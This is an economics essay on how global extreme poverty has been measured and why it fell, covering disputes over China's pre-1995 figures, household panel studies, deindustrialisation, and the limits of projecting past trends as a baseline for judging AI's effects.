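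Moatsos (2025) also criticises the $3.00 line itself. *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* lists three World Bank estimates of extreme poverty in India for the same year, 2011. The rate is 22.8 per cent with 2011 price data, 16.2 per cent with 2017 data and 27.1 per cent with 2021 data. The paper then turns to the European Union, where researchers have calculated comparable poverty lines for each country. Replacing those with one dollar line lowers measured poverty by 82 per cent in Finland and raises it by 56 per cent in Romania. This shows that one dollar amount doesn't buy the same standard of living everywhere, but it doesn't by itself show that the global trend is wrong.

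#### China before 1995

The small decline since 1980 depends mostly on China. On the World Bank's former line of $1.90 a day, China's poverty rate fell from 88 per cent in 1981 to 66 per cent in 1990 and to almost nothing by 2018. Using food prices recorded by the Chinese state, Sullivan, Moatsos and Hickel (2023), in *Capitalist reforms and extreme poverty in China*, estimate a rate of 13 per cent in 1981, 0.2 per cent in 1990, 68 per cent in 1995 and about 5 per cent in 2018. Their rate rose between 1990 and 1995 because the government stopped fixing the prices of necessities and the cost of basic needs went from 35 cents a day to $2.70, not because incomes collapsed. By these figures, China accounts for roughly two-thirds of the billion people who, according to Hickel and colleagues, fell into extreme poverty in the 1980s and 1990s.

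A recorded price measures the cost of survival only if people could buy food at that price. China rationed food, so a family with enough money for five baskets might not have been able to buy them. In his OECD chapter, Moatsos therefore made a second calculation, which held the prices of non-food goods before 1995 at their 1995 level. It put almost everyone in China below the poverty line in 1990. Both results seemed unrealistic to him, so he averaged them and published a rate of 42 per cent for 1990, warning that this was "far from resolving the problem". In *Long-Run Trends and Confidence Intervals in the Cost of Basic Needs* (2022), he still calls almost zero poverty before 1995 "very unlikely". A year later he co-authored the paper that uses the official prices.

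That paper defends them with two arguments. First, it argues that 1995 prices should not be applied to earlier years, because non-food necessities had also been cheap. Urban families spent 1 to 3 per cent of their income on rent until 1990. Second, it argues that if shortages had kept people from buying food, China's health and schooling should have been worse than those of countries with less poverty on the Bank's measure, but they were mostly better. In 1981, 60 of every 1,000 Chinese children died young, against 92 in Brazil, 117 in Indonesia and 163 in India, although China was the poorest of the four on the Bank's measure. China came first or second among five countries in 25 of 29 such comparisons.

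This is good evidence that the Bank's line overstates how badly off China was relative to India in 1981, but much weaker evidence that China's poverty rate was near zero in 1990. Sullivan and colleagues concede that China's food supply in 1981 was only 103 per cent of minimum needs, and that rationing probably kept people from buying as many baskets as their incomes implied. In their tables, China's basic-needs poverty almost disappeared between 1981 and 1990, while deaths of young children fell only from 60 to 54 per 1,000. In Mexico, where measured poverty hardly changed, child deaths fell from 69 to 45 per 1,000. Sullivan and colleagues attribute China's slow decline in child deaths to the dismantling of rural health care, which is plausible, but it also means that death rates are only a rough check on poverty rates.

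The 1990s would be a better test, because the two measures move in opposite directions then. The blog post *An extraordinary (but weak) claim about China's poverty reduction performance* (Sex, Drugs and Economics, 2024) points out that the paper compares countries only in 1981 and 1990. Between those years China's literacy rate rose from 66 to 78 per cent and its life expectancy from 67 to 69, which is consistent with either account. If two-thirds of the population had lost the means to feed themselves by 1995, there should be some trace of it in deaths or children's growth.

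The choice between these Chinese figures changes the global poverty rate. Replacing 0.2 per cent with Moatsos's average of 42 per cent adds about 480 million people to the global count for 1990, or about 9 percentage points. The global rate for that year becomes roughly 30 per cent, and the fall by 2011 becomes 13 points instead of 4. The choice also changes the conclusion about the UN's goal of halving the extreme poverty rate between 1990 and 2015. Moatsos finds that the world met the goal, while his paper with Sullivan and Hickel finds that it narrowly missed. The 13-point fall is not a measurement either, because 42 per cent is the midpoint of two figures that Moatsos himself finds unrealistic.

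#### Other replies

Ravallion objected in 2010 that poor people change what they eat when prices change, so a fixed basket costs more than they pay. In the grain and beans example, if the price of grain triples to $1.20 a kilogram, the old mix costs 71 cents, but 600 grams of beans meet both requirements for 60 cents. Allen agreed that people switch foods but thought the effect was overstated, and linear programming accounts for switching by finding the cheapest diet at each set of prices. These diets are unrealistic in rich countries, as the World Bank's *Global poverty today, the 1908 winter in St. Petersburg, and 'controversy bias'* notes, but few people there live near subsistence.

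The non-food part of Moatsos's line is more open to question. He has no prices for rent, cloth and fuel, so he adds them as a mark-up on the cost of food. When food prices rise eightfold, as they did in China between 1990 and 1995, the allowance for rent and clothing also rises about eightfold. Moatsos warns that the mark-up is probably too small where food is very cheap and too large where food is expensive. Both errors would exaggerate China's jump in poverty.

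In *Against Hickelism*, published on Noahpinion, Noah Smith replied to an earlier version of Hickel's argument, in which the number of people living on less than $7.40 a day had risen to 4.2 billion. Smith shows that the share of people in poverty has fallen in nearly every region at both $1.90 and $5.50 a day, and that it has fallen substantially even when China is excluded. He adds that a rise in income from $1.90 to $7.39 a day transforms a person's life but doesn't register as progress at the $7.40 line. His reply answers the charge that a very low line hides a lack of improvement above it, but not the argument from basic needs, because the higher lines use the same conversion rates that Hickel and colleagues reject.

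Life expectancy and schooling can be measured without conversion rates. Sullivan and colleagues' tables show both rising during the 1980s in all five countries they compare. In Indonesia, the share of people unable to afford basic needs rose from 33 to 41 per cent between 1981 and 1990, yet infant deaths fell from 83 to 62 per 1,000 births and life expectancy rose from 58 to 62 years. Vaccines and clinics can save lives while food becomes less affordable, so this doesn't prove that poverty fell. But Sullivan and colleagues use the same kind of indicator to support their finding of low poverty in China, and for Indonesia it counts against their series.

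### Facts and definitions

Better archives could settle part of this dispute. Historians could use them to find out what Chinese households bought in the 1980s and at what prices, whether rents and cloth rose as fast as food, and how food prices have moved in poor countries since the International Labour Organization stopped collecting them. Ravallion accepts that price comparisons are a problem, and in *Toward Better Global Poverty Measures* he lists the prices that poor people face among the longstanding concerns about the Bank's method.

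Historical records cannot settle how poverty should be defined. Hickel and colleagues define extreme poverty as being unable to buy a fixed physical minimum. The World Bank defines it by the standards of the poorest countries' governments, and its *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed* (2026) defends the $3.00 line partly on that ground. In 2016 a commission led by the economist Anthony Atkinson recommended that the Bank publish a basic-needs measure alongside its own. The Bank declined, saying that it was not its place to tell countries how to measure poverty.

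Ravallion (2019), in *On Measuring Global Poverty*, also criticises absolute lines for ignoring how a person's welfare depends on the society around them. A line based on physical needs can also be set higher. When Moatsos priced a healthy diet instead of a barely adequate one, he found that 83 per cent of the world was poor in 1820 and about 31 per cent, or 2.4 billion people, in 2018. By that definition, the number of poor people has tripled in two centuries, while the poverty rate has fallen by more than half.

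### Which stretches can support an extrapolation

The nineteenth-century part of the record can't serve as a baseline for judging the social effects of AI. Estimates of global extreme poverty in 1820 range from 76 to 84 per cent among scholars who use national accounts, but evidence from wages and early consumption surveys suggests much lower rates in at least Britain and India. Extreme poverty had largely disappeared from Western Europe and North America by 1970, but the speed of the global decline before 1950 is unknown.

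The World Bank and Moatsos agree that the global poverty rate fell substantially between 1950 and 1980. It started at about 60 per cent on the Bank's measure and at between 50 and 60 per cent on Moatsos's. Both infer most of the fall from GDP. The global trend from 1980 to 1995 depends on which Chinese prices one accepts, but some national records are clearer. India's basic-needs poverty rate, for example, fell from 49 per cent in 1980 to 32 per cent in 2000 and 23 per cent in 2010.

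The period from the late 1990s to about 2011 is the only one in which poverty fell on every measure, including that of Hickel and colleagues. The basic-needs series has no food prices after 2008, and its critics no longer trust it after 2011, so the World Bank's surveys are the main evidence for the most recent years.

Even if every figure were exact, poverty would not have fallen at a single pace over the two centuries. Moatsos's estimated poverty rate fell slowly until 1956, faster until 2001, and faster still until 2014. The table projects each of these three paces forward from his 2018 estimate of 10 per cent, assuming a world population of 8.5 billion in 2030.

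| Period used as the trend | Average yearly fall in the rate | Rate in 2030 | People in extreme poverty in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1956 | 0.3% | 9.6% | 820 million |
| 1956–2001 | 1.5% | 8.3% | 710 million |
| 2001–2014 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 450 million |
| 1820–2018, whole record | 1.0% | 8.8% | 750 million |

An analyst who cites "the two-hundred-year trend" as the baseline for a world without AI could mean any of these rows, which differ by up to 370 million people. The third row has the best data, but it covers only thirteen years, and the decline has since stalled.

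## What drove the decline

Projecting the past decline in poverty into the AI era assumes that its causes will continue. Economists have looked for those causes in national statistics, which show how far poverty fell where economies grew, and in surveys that track the same households for many years. The national statistics point to fast growth in a few large Asian countries, which economists usually explain by the movement of farm workers into export factories. The household surveys fit this explanation poorly, because most families that left poverty did so without changing sector.

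### Growth and distribution

A country's poverty rate can fall because average income rises or because poor people receive a larger share of the total. In 1992 the economists Gaurav Datt and Martin Ravallion published a method for separating the two effects. They calculate the effect of growth by applying the actual change in average income while holding everyone's share constant, and the effect of distribution by applying the actual change in shares while holding average income constant.

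*change in poverty rate = growth part + distribution part + remainder*

The table shows the share of people living on less than $3.00 a day for four combinations of average income and inequality, calculated with the bell-curve formula that historians use for years without surveys.

| Average income | Gini index 0.4 | Gini index 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $4.00 a day | 49% | 57% |
| $8.00 a day | 17% | 29% |

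Suppose a country's average income doubles from $4.00 to $8.00 a day over twenty years, while its Gini index rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Poverty falls by 20 percentage points, from 49 to 29 per cent. Growth alone would have cut it by 32 points, to 17 per cent, while the rise in inequality alone would have added 8. The remaining 4 points arise because the same rise in inequality adds more poverty at an average income of $8.00 than at $4.00. Growth therefore accounts for 160 per cent of the fall. Shares above 100 per cent are normal for countries like China, where inequality widened as incomes rose.

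Aart Kraay of the World Bank applied such a decomposition to developing countries in the 1980s and 1990s and found that, over the medium run, growth in average income accounted for most of the variation in how poverty changed. Mahler also attributes much of the global decline since 1950 to growth, especially in East and South Asia.

Distribution can still matter a good deal in a single country. Extreme poverty in Bangladesh fell steadily from the 1990s to the mid-2010s. *When Poverty Fell Faster Than Politics Could Keep Up* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) reports that the decline then slowed, even though headline growth accelerated, and that inequality widened.

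The split between growth and distribution is arithmetic, and it doesn't identify what caused either part. If a government lets farmers sell their crops at market prices, average income rises, and poor people's share of total income may rise too. The method would then attribute part of that one reform's effect to growth and part to distribution.

#### Madagascar

Redistribution can end extreme poverty only where average income is above the poverty line of $3.00 a day, and in Madagascar it is below. Suppose the average person there consumes about $2.40 worth of goods a day. If the government shared everything out equally, everyone would have $2.40 and the extreme poverty rate would rise to 100 per cent. The poorest would still be much better off, and a measure of how far people fall below the line would improve.

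In an imaginary country with an average income of $8.00 and a Gini index of 0.4, transfers worth about 2 per cent of national income would bring every poor person up to $3.00, if officials could find them all and deliver the money at no cost.

Madagascar first needs a great deal of growth. At a Gini index of 0.4, average consumption would have to reach about $16 a day before the poverty rate fell to 3 per cent. From $2.40 a day, that would take about 25 years at 8 per cent annual growth and about 96 years at 2 per cent. Madagascar's GDP per person is lower now than it was at independence in 1960.

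### Growth in Asia

China, India, Indonesia, Vietnam and Bangladesh produced most of the global decline in extreme poverty. *Moving Out of Poverty* (Shrestha, 2026) attributes their progress to sustained growth, foreign investment, exports and industry. From the mid-1990s, GDP per person grew by 8 per cent a year in China and by more than 4 per cent in Vietnam, India and Bangladesh. Over 27 years, growth of 8 per cent a year multiplies income by eight, and growth of 4 per cent almost triples it. Indonesia fell into a deep recession in 1998, after the Asian financial crisis, and then resumed growing.

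China's growth came first from farms and later from export factories. Around 1980 the government broke up collective farming, gave households their own plots to work under contract and paid them more for their crops. In *China's (Uneven) Progress Against Poverty* (2007), Ravallion and Shaohua Chen found that rural growth reduced poverty far more than urban growth did between 1980 and 2001, and agriculture far more than industry or services. Foreign trade had little short-term effect. Factories became more important after China passed its first company law in 1993, began privatising state firms in the late 1990s and joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Sullivan and colleagues, who use China's official food prices, would date the gains differently because poverty in their series rises sharply in the early 1990s.

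China accounts for much of the global decline in extreme poverty, but its share is easy to exaggerate. Our World in Data's *Was the global decline of extreme poverty only due to China?* reports that the extreme poverty rate fell from 43 to 10 per cent worldwide between 1990 and 2025, and from 33 to 12 per cent in the world without China. Those rates imply that China accounts for about three-fifths of the fall in the number of extremely poor people since 1990. Open Philanthropy's figure of 75 per cent covers forty years, including the 1980s, when the World Bank's estimates show China's poverty falling steeply. Other Asian countries account for more than the rest of the global fall, because the number of extremely poor people in Africa grew.

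Reforms like China's are hard to repeat because a government can break up collective farms only once. Part of the decline in poverty that people project into the future therefore came from a cause that no longer operates.

#### Nepal

Nepal cut extreme poverty from seven in ten people in 1995 to fewer than one in 40 in 2022. Among the countries Shrestha compares, only China matched that pace. Nepal's GDP per person grew by only 3.1 per cent a year, and foreign direct investment averaged 0.2 per cent of GDP, against 3 per cent in China and 5.4 per cent in Vietnam. Nepal now has a lower rate of extreme poverty than Indonesia, India or Bangladesh, which are considerably richer.

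GDP growth of that size can't explain the result. If average consumption had risen by 3.1 per cent a year and the Gini index had stayed at 0.35, the bell-curve formula would give Nepal a poverty rate of about 22 per cent in 2022. Money sent home by the millions of Nepalis working abroad probably explains much of the gap. It has been worth more than a fifth of GDP in recent years. GDP leaves it out, but household surveys count what families buy with it. Nepal shows that a country can end most extreme poverty without many factories of its own, although its people needed jobs in other countries' growing economies.

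#### Convergence since 2000

For decades after 1960, poor countries as a group did not grow faster than rich ones. Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* dates stronger catch-up growth from the late 1980s and absolute convergence from 2000. Absolute convergence means that poorer countries grow faster on average, whatever their schooling, policies or institutions. Conditional convergence is a weaker pattern, in which poorer countries grow faster only than richer countries that are similar in those respects.

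A country that grows at 4 per cent a year while the richest economies grow at 2 per cent takes about 36 years to halve the ratio of their incomes to its own. *Converging to Convergence*, by Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You, traces the recent shift toward convergence both to faster growth in poor countries and to slower growth in rich ones. Only the faster growth lifts anyone out of poverty. Tests of convergence usually give each country equal weight, Lesotho as much as China, so the result can be strong even when few people escape poverty.

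The period of absolute convergence is also only about 25 years long, which is a short record for predicting that poor countries will keep catching up. It includes the years when China's demand for oil, metals and crops raised incomes in the countries that exported them.

### Following households out of poverty

National figures describe an average household, which is usually much richer than families near the poverty line. *How Poverty Fell* (Armentano, Niehaus and Vogl, 2026) instead examines what changed in the lives of poor families in China, India, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa, which together accounted for 75 per cent of the global decline in extreme poverty between 1990 and 2015. Over those years, the share of the world's population living below the paper's poverty line of $2.15 a day at 2017 prices fell from 36 to 9 per cent.

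*How Poverty Fell* studies countries that have two kinds of long-running survey. A repeated cross-section interviews a new sample of households each time, so it represents the nation well but can't track any of them over time. A panel returns to the same households, so it can show who left poverty and who fell into it. The 2025 draft lists the surveys.

| Country | Repeated cross-sections | Panel | Panel rounds | Panel follows households that move |
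|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1988–2013 | 1989–2015, 8 provinces | 10 | No |
| India | 1988–2012 | 1993–2012, rural only in 1993 | 3 | No |
| Indonesia | 1994–2015 | 1993–2015, 13 provinces | 5 | Yes |
| Mexico | 1984–2014 | 2002–2012 | 3 | Yes |
| South Africa | 1995–2015 | 2008–2017 | 5 | Yes |

The Indian data end in 2012, before the survey redesign that the Center for Global Development blames for much of the doubt about India's decline in poverty. The panels mostly measure poverty by income, because interviewers can trace income to a farm, a wage or a transfer, and China's panel has no consumption data.

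#### Young and old together

The repeated cross-sections suggest that poverty fell because people became less poor during their own lives, rather than because better-schooled young people replaced their poorer parents in the population. In any given year, households headed by people of 30, 50 or 70 were about equally likely to be poor, and the poverty rate fell over time at every age. Children entered adulthood less poor than their parents had been, but by then their parents' poverty rate had fallen to a similar level.

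The decline in poverty was similar at every age, so Armentano and colleagues attribute nearly all of it to changes within generations. An ageing population can't explain this pattern, and neither can any cause that helped only the young.

The way poverty is measured weakens this conclusion a little. Statisticians classify a whole household as poor or not poor, and in these countries several generations often live together. If a daughter finishes school and gets a job that lifts her household out of poverty, the figures would show her parents and grandparents gaining as much as she does, even though her schooling was the cause. Education could therefore matter more than the age pattern suggests.

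#### Leaving poverty and falling back

The panels show large movements both out of poverty and into it. Altiorem's *How poverty fell*, a summary of the 2026 version, reports that the share of initially poor households that were no longer poor in the last round ranged from 45 per cent in rural India to 67 per cent in China. Among households that were not poor at the start, between 13 per cent in Indonesia and 34 per cent in Mexico were poor at the end.

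For example, if 60 of 100 households are poor, and half of the poor escape while a fifth of the others fall into poverty, then 30 households leave, 8 enter and the rate drops from 60 to 38 per cent. If the chances of leaving and entering stay the same, the rate falls more slowly each period until it settles at about 29 per cent. At that point about 14 households leave poverty and 14 enter it each period, so the rate no longer falls even though half of poor households still escape.

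The global decline could stall in this way even if all the causes of the earlier decline were still at work. If so, a constant rate of decline was never the right thing to expect. To keep poverty falling at its old pace, growth would have to keep raising families' odds of leaving poverty or lowering their odds of falling back. The panels end by 2017, so they can't show whether this has happened since 2019.

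Some of the measured movement into and out of poverty is probably not real. A farmer who forgets to mention a crop sale in one interview appears to fall into poverty and then to escape it in the next. Incomes also swing more than living standards, because families save and borrow. Armentano and colleagues checked their results against consumption where they could and found the same broad pattern, but people misreport consumption as well. The researchers also found that poor families' housing quality changed less from one survey round to the next than their other spending.

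Armentano and colleagues call escaping poverty a "slippery slope" rather than a trap. A poverty trap, in the strict sense, is a level of income or productive assets below which households lose ground and above which they gain. Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2026), in *A note on the identification of poverty traps*, defend earlier evidence for one. That evidence comes from a programme by the Bangladeshi charity BRAC that gave assets to more than 3,000 very poor households. The assets moved these households into a range of wealth where few households normally are and where any threshold would be, so the researchers could test whether the wealth of households on either side of it diverged. Dean Karlan, Raswan and Christopher Udry reanalysed the data and dispute the result. Balboni and colleagues reply that the two analyses agree after allowing for differences between households.

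The two findings concern different people. National surveys cover everyone below $2.15 a day, while BRAC selects the poorest in each village. Most poor families could be climbing out of poverty gradually while a minority are stuck in a poverty trap, and the average chance of escaping would not reveal that minority.

#### What changed when families escaped

Theories of development predict that people leave poverty when they move to a city, leave farming, take a wage job or have a woman in the household start work. Vogl (2025), in *Trends in Health, Education, and Poverty Reduction in LMICs*, reports that these changes account for a minority of the decline. Armentano and colleagues find that, in all but a few cases, most of the households that left poverty did so without making the predicted change.

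Among households that escaped, Altiorem reports that 37 per cent in China and 21 per cent in India moved out of agriculture. The other patterns differ by country:

- In China, India and Indonesia, self-employment went with falling poverty, whereas in the richer economies of Mexico and South Africa most of the decline came through wage work.
- Families who moved from one rural area to another account for nearly a third of the decline in Indonesia. Moves from the countryside to cities contributed modestly in South Africa.
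- Households in which a woman started work account for 43 per cent of net exits in South Africa. In China, nearly half of the decline occurred in households where a woman stopped working, probably because the family could now afford it.

Families that fell into poverty had often made the same changes as families that escaped it, such as leaving farming. The number of people who leave farming is therefore a poor guide to how many will escape poverty.

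### Transfers and aid

According to Armentano and colleagues, government and family transfers were not a large part of the income gains that took households over the poverty line in any of the five countries. Transfers tended to rise as families fell into poverty and shrink as they climbed out. In VoxDev's *How has global poverty fallen* (2025), Vogl describes them as a safety net that reaches people during bad spells.

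This reflects the size and timing of past payments and is weak evidence of what a transfer can do. In the Indian state of Bihar, the government gave 155,000 very poor households headed by women an asset such as livestock, along with training, coaching and some weeks of income support. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Graduation Program Scale?*, compared village councils chosen by lottery for the programme with others that were not chosen. Consumption per person rose by 27 to 29 per cent, and the gain lasted more than a year after the programme ended. Monthly income was at least double that of the comparison group, and families borrowed 60 per cent less.

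The Bihar programme also shows a weakness of income accounting. A woman who receives two goats and builds up a herd earns her living from self-employment. A survey three years later would record no transfer, and income accounting would attribute her escape from poverty to her own business. The small share of transfers in the household data therefore understates the effect of any programme that hands out assets or pays for schooling.

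In 2019 a new government in Mexico abruptly ended a programme of cash payments to poor families, originally called Progresa. Vogl and two co-authors compared places where many families had received the money with places where few had. In the places that had depended most on the payments, enrolment among teenage boys fell by 12 percentage points and the share of boys at work rose by 8 points, mainly in construction. The boys' household incomes may well have risen at first, so a poverty count that year could have shown an improvement.

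Foreign aid can't have driven much of the global decline directly. Most of the decline took place in China and India, where aid since 1990 has been worth about 1 per cent of national income or less. Economists have no agreed estimate of aid's share, partly because they still disagree about whether aid raises growth. Aid's effect on survival is clearer. Vogl notes that the drugs that reduced HIV deaths in South Africa depended heavily on foreign money, and warns that recent cuts put that progress at risk. Aid that keeps poor people alive can even raise measured poverty, because survivors who are still poor remain in the count.

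### Whether factories did it

The household evidence rules out the simplest factory explanation, that poor families mostly escaped poverty by moving from farm work to factory work. Other versions are harder to rule out, partly because of how Armentano and colleagues classify households.

In this classification, a family counts as agricultural if most of its working members farm. For example, a family might have four adults who earn equal amounts from farming and live on $1.60 per person a day. If one son takes a factory job that pays as much as the other three earn together, the family's income rises by half to $2.40 per person, above the $2.15 poverty line. Three of its four workers still farm, so the family is counted as having escaped poverty while staying in agriculture.

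The surveys probably also miss many of the families that left farming altogether. China's and India's panels did not follow households that moved, and China's kept only 52 per cent of its original households to the final round. Hundreds of millions of Chinese people left the countryside for coastal cities during those years. The panel does not cover what happened to those who took their whole household with them, many of whom must have done well.

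Factories could have helped even families that never sent anyone to work in one, because farmers have to pay the remaining labourers more when employers hire young people away from villages. King's Global Affairs describes a similar effect in Bangladesh, where migration to cities and overseas raised rural incomes by making rural labour scarcer. Armentano and colleagues point out that this effect could explain the household data only if wages rose a lot when a few workers left. One of their results suggests that pay did matter. Among Chinese households that escaped poverty, the share of income from wages rose even though moves from wage work to self-employment were more common than the reverse.

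Part of the case for the factory story came from an accounting method that Ravallion and Monika Huppi introduced in 1991. It doesn't need a panel, only the size and poverty rate of each sector at two dates. Suppose half of farm households and a fifth of other households are poor, and 10 households in every 100 leave farming. The method multiplies 10 by the 30-point difference and attributes a 3-point fall in poverty to the move, even if none of those households became richer. It would then have to record an offsetting rise in poverty elsewhere. Using panels, Armentano and colleagues find that households that moved *into* farming also contributed to the decline in every country except Mexico. The older method counts such moves as adding to poverty in every country except Indonesia.

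Better farming is a rival explanation that fits the same facts. New seeds, fertiliser, roads and freer crop markets could have raised what families earned from their own land, letting them leave poverty without changing sector, as most who left poverty did. Ravallion and Chen's finding that agriculture accounted for most of the decline in China supports this explanation. If factory hiring raised farm incomes, poor farmers will suffer when factories stop hiring, including farmers who have never worked in one, but if farm productivity raised them, poverty could keep falling in countries that never build many factories.

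Accounting exercises cannot show which of these explanations is right, because they record where families were when they became richer, not why. To find the cause, researchers would need to compare districts that gained export factories with similar districts that did not, or find a reform that changed farming in some places but not others. Vogl calls the household facts "guard rails" for such studies. These facts already rule out some explanations, such as that most people escaped poverty by moving to a city, at least in the three countries whose panels follow migrants.

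### The factory route before AI

Factories were offering fewer jobs well before AI became a concern. According to a Center for Global Development commentary, the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik argues that in the countries that industrialised early, the share of workers in manufacturing rose for a long time and began to fall only once incomes were high. Today's developing countries reach a lower peak, and at lower incomes. In his account, automation and a growing need for skilled workers have left modern factories with less use for large numbers of former farmers.

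Rodrik's original paper, *Premature Deindustrialization* (2016), found that Asian countries and exporters of manufactured goods had largely escaped the trend, while Latin America had suffered most. The 2025 draft of *How Poverty Fell* similarly finds that industry's share of jobs rose in China, India and Indonesia and fell in Mexico and South Africa over the years its panels cover. The three Asian countries also cut poverty fastest. This is consistent with factory jobs driving the decline in poverty, but five countries are too few to establish it, and the Asian ones differ from the other two in many other ways.

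Rodrik thinks Vietnam, Bangladesh and parts of East Africa may industrialise through manufacturing for another generation, but no longer sees it as a general route to development. Services such as shops, restaurants and care already employ most people in poor countries, and Rodrik thinks most future jobs will be there too. It will be hard to make these services more productive without cutting workers. About 1.2 billion young people will reach working age over the next decade, and the Center for Global Development estimates that there will be about 420 million jobs for them.

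An analyst who compares poor countries in 2035 with the factory-led growth of 2000–13 will find a shortfall in industrial jobs. Much of that shortfall would have existed without AI. Any estimate of the export work lost to AI has to subtract a decline that was under way decades earlier.

### Poor people's jobs today

Most poor adults already work. The World Bank finds that the share of adults with a job is only 6 percentage points lower in poor households than in others, but poor households earn far less per member. The Bank estimates that if 75 per cent of working-age adults in poor households had jobs, extreme poverty would fall by a fifth, or about 160 million people. Most of the gain would go to people near the poverty line, in families where the adults without work are mainly women. If poor workers earned as much as similar workers who are not poor, the Bank estimates that extreme poverty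 would fall by nearly half, and the poorest would gain most.

These calculations show where the income shortfall is, but not how to remove it. A poor farmer may earn less than a better-off neighbour with the same schooling because the neighbour has irrigated land or lives beside a road. If millions of farmers grew more at once, crop prices would fall and offset some of the gain. But the relative size of the two figures is consistent with the household panels, in which most families became richer by earning more in the sector where they already worked.

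For the poorest economies, the Bank therefore recommends first making farms and household businesses more productive and bringing more women into work. It expects better-paid jobs to follow as firms grow. Governments usually try to attract quite different industries. Gill (2026), in *Jobs for the next generation*, notes that poor people work mostly outside the five sectors where the Bank focuses its own job-creation efforts.

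The share of adults in poor households who had jobs also fell between 2003 and 2024 in 88 of the 138 economies for which the Bank has figures. Generative AI reached the public only in the last two of those years, so anyone attributing a further fall by 2030 to AI would first need to compare it with this earlier decline.

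## How well past trends have predicted poverty

Between 1990 and 2010, the share of people in developing countries who lived in extreme poverty halved. In 2015, governments adopted the goal of ending extreme poverty by 2030, which they will miss by hundreds of millions of people. Growth in the poorest countries was weaker than forecasters had expected. But the global trend would have flattened even if growth had matched the forecasts, because of how incomes are spread within countries and where the remaining poor people live.

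### Extending a curve or building a projection

Trend extrapolation projects extreme poverty from the past global rate alone, without information about which countries the poor live in. The rate fell from 43 per cent in 1990 to 10 per cent in 2025. If it continues to fall in a straight line, by just under one percentage point a year, extreme poverty ends in the mid-2030s. If it instead falls by a constant 4.1 per cent a year, 3.5 per cent of the world is still extremely poor in 2050.

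Analysts project poverty country by country. They use the World Bank's method for filling gaps between surveys, which assumes that inequality stays the same, but they raise incomes in line with forecast growth. They multiply each country's projected poverty rate by the United Nations' population forecast to get the number of poor people, and add up the countries to get the world total.

Kenny and Gehan (2023), in *Scenarios for Future Global Growth to 2050*, lower the poverty line instead of raising incomes, which gives the same answer. They expect Africa's average income to be about 1.76 times as high in 2050 as in 2019. In a country that grows by that much, the people living on less than $2.15 a day in 2050 will correspond to those who lived on less than $1.22 in 2019, so the projection depends heavily on how many people were far below the line at the start.

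The growth figure usually comes from national accounts, which often show faster growth than household surveys do. Chandy, Ledlie and Penciakova corrected for this in *The Final Countdown* (Brookings Institution, 2013). They found that each percentage point of consumption growth in the national accounts corresponded to 0.81 points in consumption surveys, and to 0.54 points in India. If the national accounts show growth of 5 per cent a year for ten years, incomes rise by 63 per cent without the correction, 49 per cent with it, and 31 per cent with the Indian figure. Kenny and Gehan do not make this correction, so their method predicts less poverty for the same growth.

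Chandy and colleagues also had to guess how inequality would change. They held it fixed because they could find no consistent trend, then tested how much this mattered. Their central estimate was that 5.4 per cent of people in developing countries would be extremely poor in 2030. This became 3.2 to 9.7 per cent when they assumed that the poorest 40 per cent of each country would gain or lose a quarter of a percentage point of total consumption every year, with the richest tenth losing or gaining the same amount. Raising or lowering annual growth by two percentage points gave almost the same range, 3.1 to 9.7 per cent. Varying both inequality and growth gave a range of 1.4 to 15.2 per cent.

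### Why steady growth doesn't give a steady fall

Suppose a country's average income grows by 4 per cent a year for sixty years, while its Gini index stays at 0.4. At the start, 90 per cent of its people live on less than $3.00 a day. The bell-curve formula used to estimate historical poverty rates gives the following path for the country's poverty rate.

| Year | Average income per day | Poverty rate | Fall over the decade (percentage points) | Fall as a share of the earlier rate |
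|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.53 | 90.0% | | |
| 10 | $2.26 | 77.4% | 12.6 | 14% |
| 20 | $3.35 | 58.9% | 18.5 | 24% |
| 30 | $4.95 | 38.0% | 20.9 | 35% |
| 40 | $7.33 | 20.2% | 17.8 | 47% |
| 50 | $10.85 | 8.7% | 11.5 | 57% |
| 60 | $16.06 | 2.9% | 5.8 | 66% |

The number of people who leave poverty in a year depends on how many are just below the poverty line. Modest growth lifts many people above the line when about half the population is poor, because that is when the most people have incomes near it. The same growth lifts far fewer when 90 or 10 per cent are poor. In an economy growing at a steady rate, about 10 per cent of people would still be poor in year 48, even though a straight-line projection made in year 30 from the previous decade's fall would have shown poverty ending around then.

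In the last column, by contrast, the fall keeps getting faster as a percentage of the earlier rate, so a forecast that assumes a constant percentage fall would be too pessimistic about this country. The shape of the distribution therefore can't by itself explain why the world has fallen behind the World Bank's 2000–13 trend, which assumes a constant percentage fall.

Countries may reduce poverty more slowly than the formula predicts once few people remain poor. Remoteness or discrimination may cut the last people in poverty off from growth. Chandy and colleagues cite research by Ravallion which finds that progress slows, on average, once a country's poverty rate drops below 10 per cent.

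The number of people just below the poverty line also fell worldwide. The line was $1.25 a day when Chandy and colleagues wrote, so growth of about 4 per cent, shared equally, would lift everyone living on $1.20 to $1.25 over it. That group numbered a little over 100 million people throughout the 1990s and 85 million in 2010. In their central projection it shrank to 56 million in 2020 and 28 million in 2030. They expected consumption to grow by an average of 3.4 per cent a year, faster than in the 1990s or the 2000s, but still found that poverty could not keep falling at its old pace beyond about 2020.

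### Why the world rate follows the slowest countries

A second calculation assumes a world of two countries that grow at different rates. Both start with 60 per cent of their people in extreme poverty. One has 80 million people, and its average income grows by 5 per cent a year and its population by 0.5 per cent. The other has 20 million people, and its average income never grows while its population rises by 2.5 per cent a year. In *Past, Present, and Future*, Mahler (2026) reports population growth of roughly 0.5 per cent a year for countries with less than 10 per cent of their people in extreme poverty, and roughly 2.5 per cent for countries with more.

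| Year | Poverty rate, growing country | Poverty rate, stagnant country | Extremely poor people (millions) | World poverty rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60 | 60% |
| 10 | 34% | 60% | 44 | 40% |
| 20 | 14% | 60% | 32 | 27% |
| 30 | 4% | 60% | 29 | 22% |
| 40 | 1% | 60% | 33 | 22% |
| 50 | 0% | 60% | 41 | 24% |

In this two-country example, world poverty falls quickly, stalls and then rises, even though each country's economic growth, inequality and population growth stay constant. An analyst in year 20 who extended the past percentage fall would forecast a poverty rate of 12 per cent in year 40, or 18 million poor people, but the actual number would be 33 million. Even if the stagnant country cut its rate from 60 to 57 per cent between years 30 and 40, the number of poor people in the world would still rise from 29 to 31 million.

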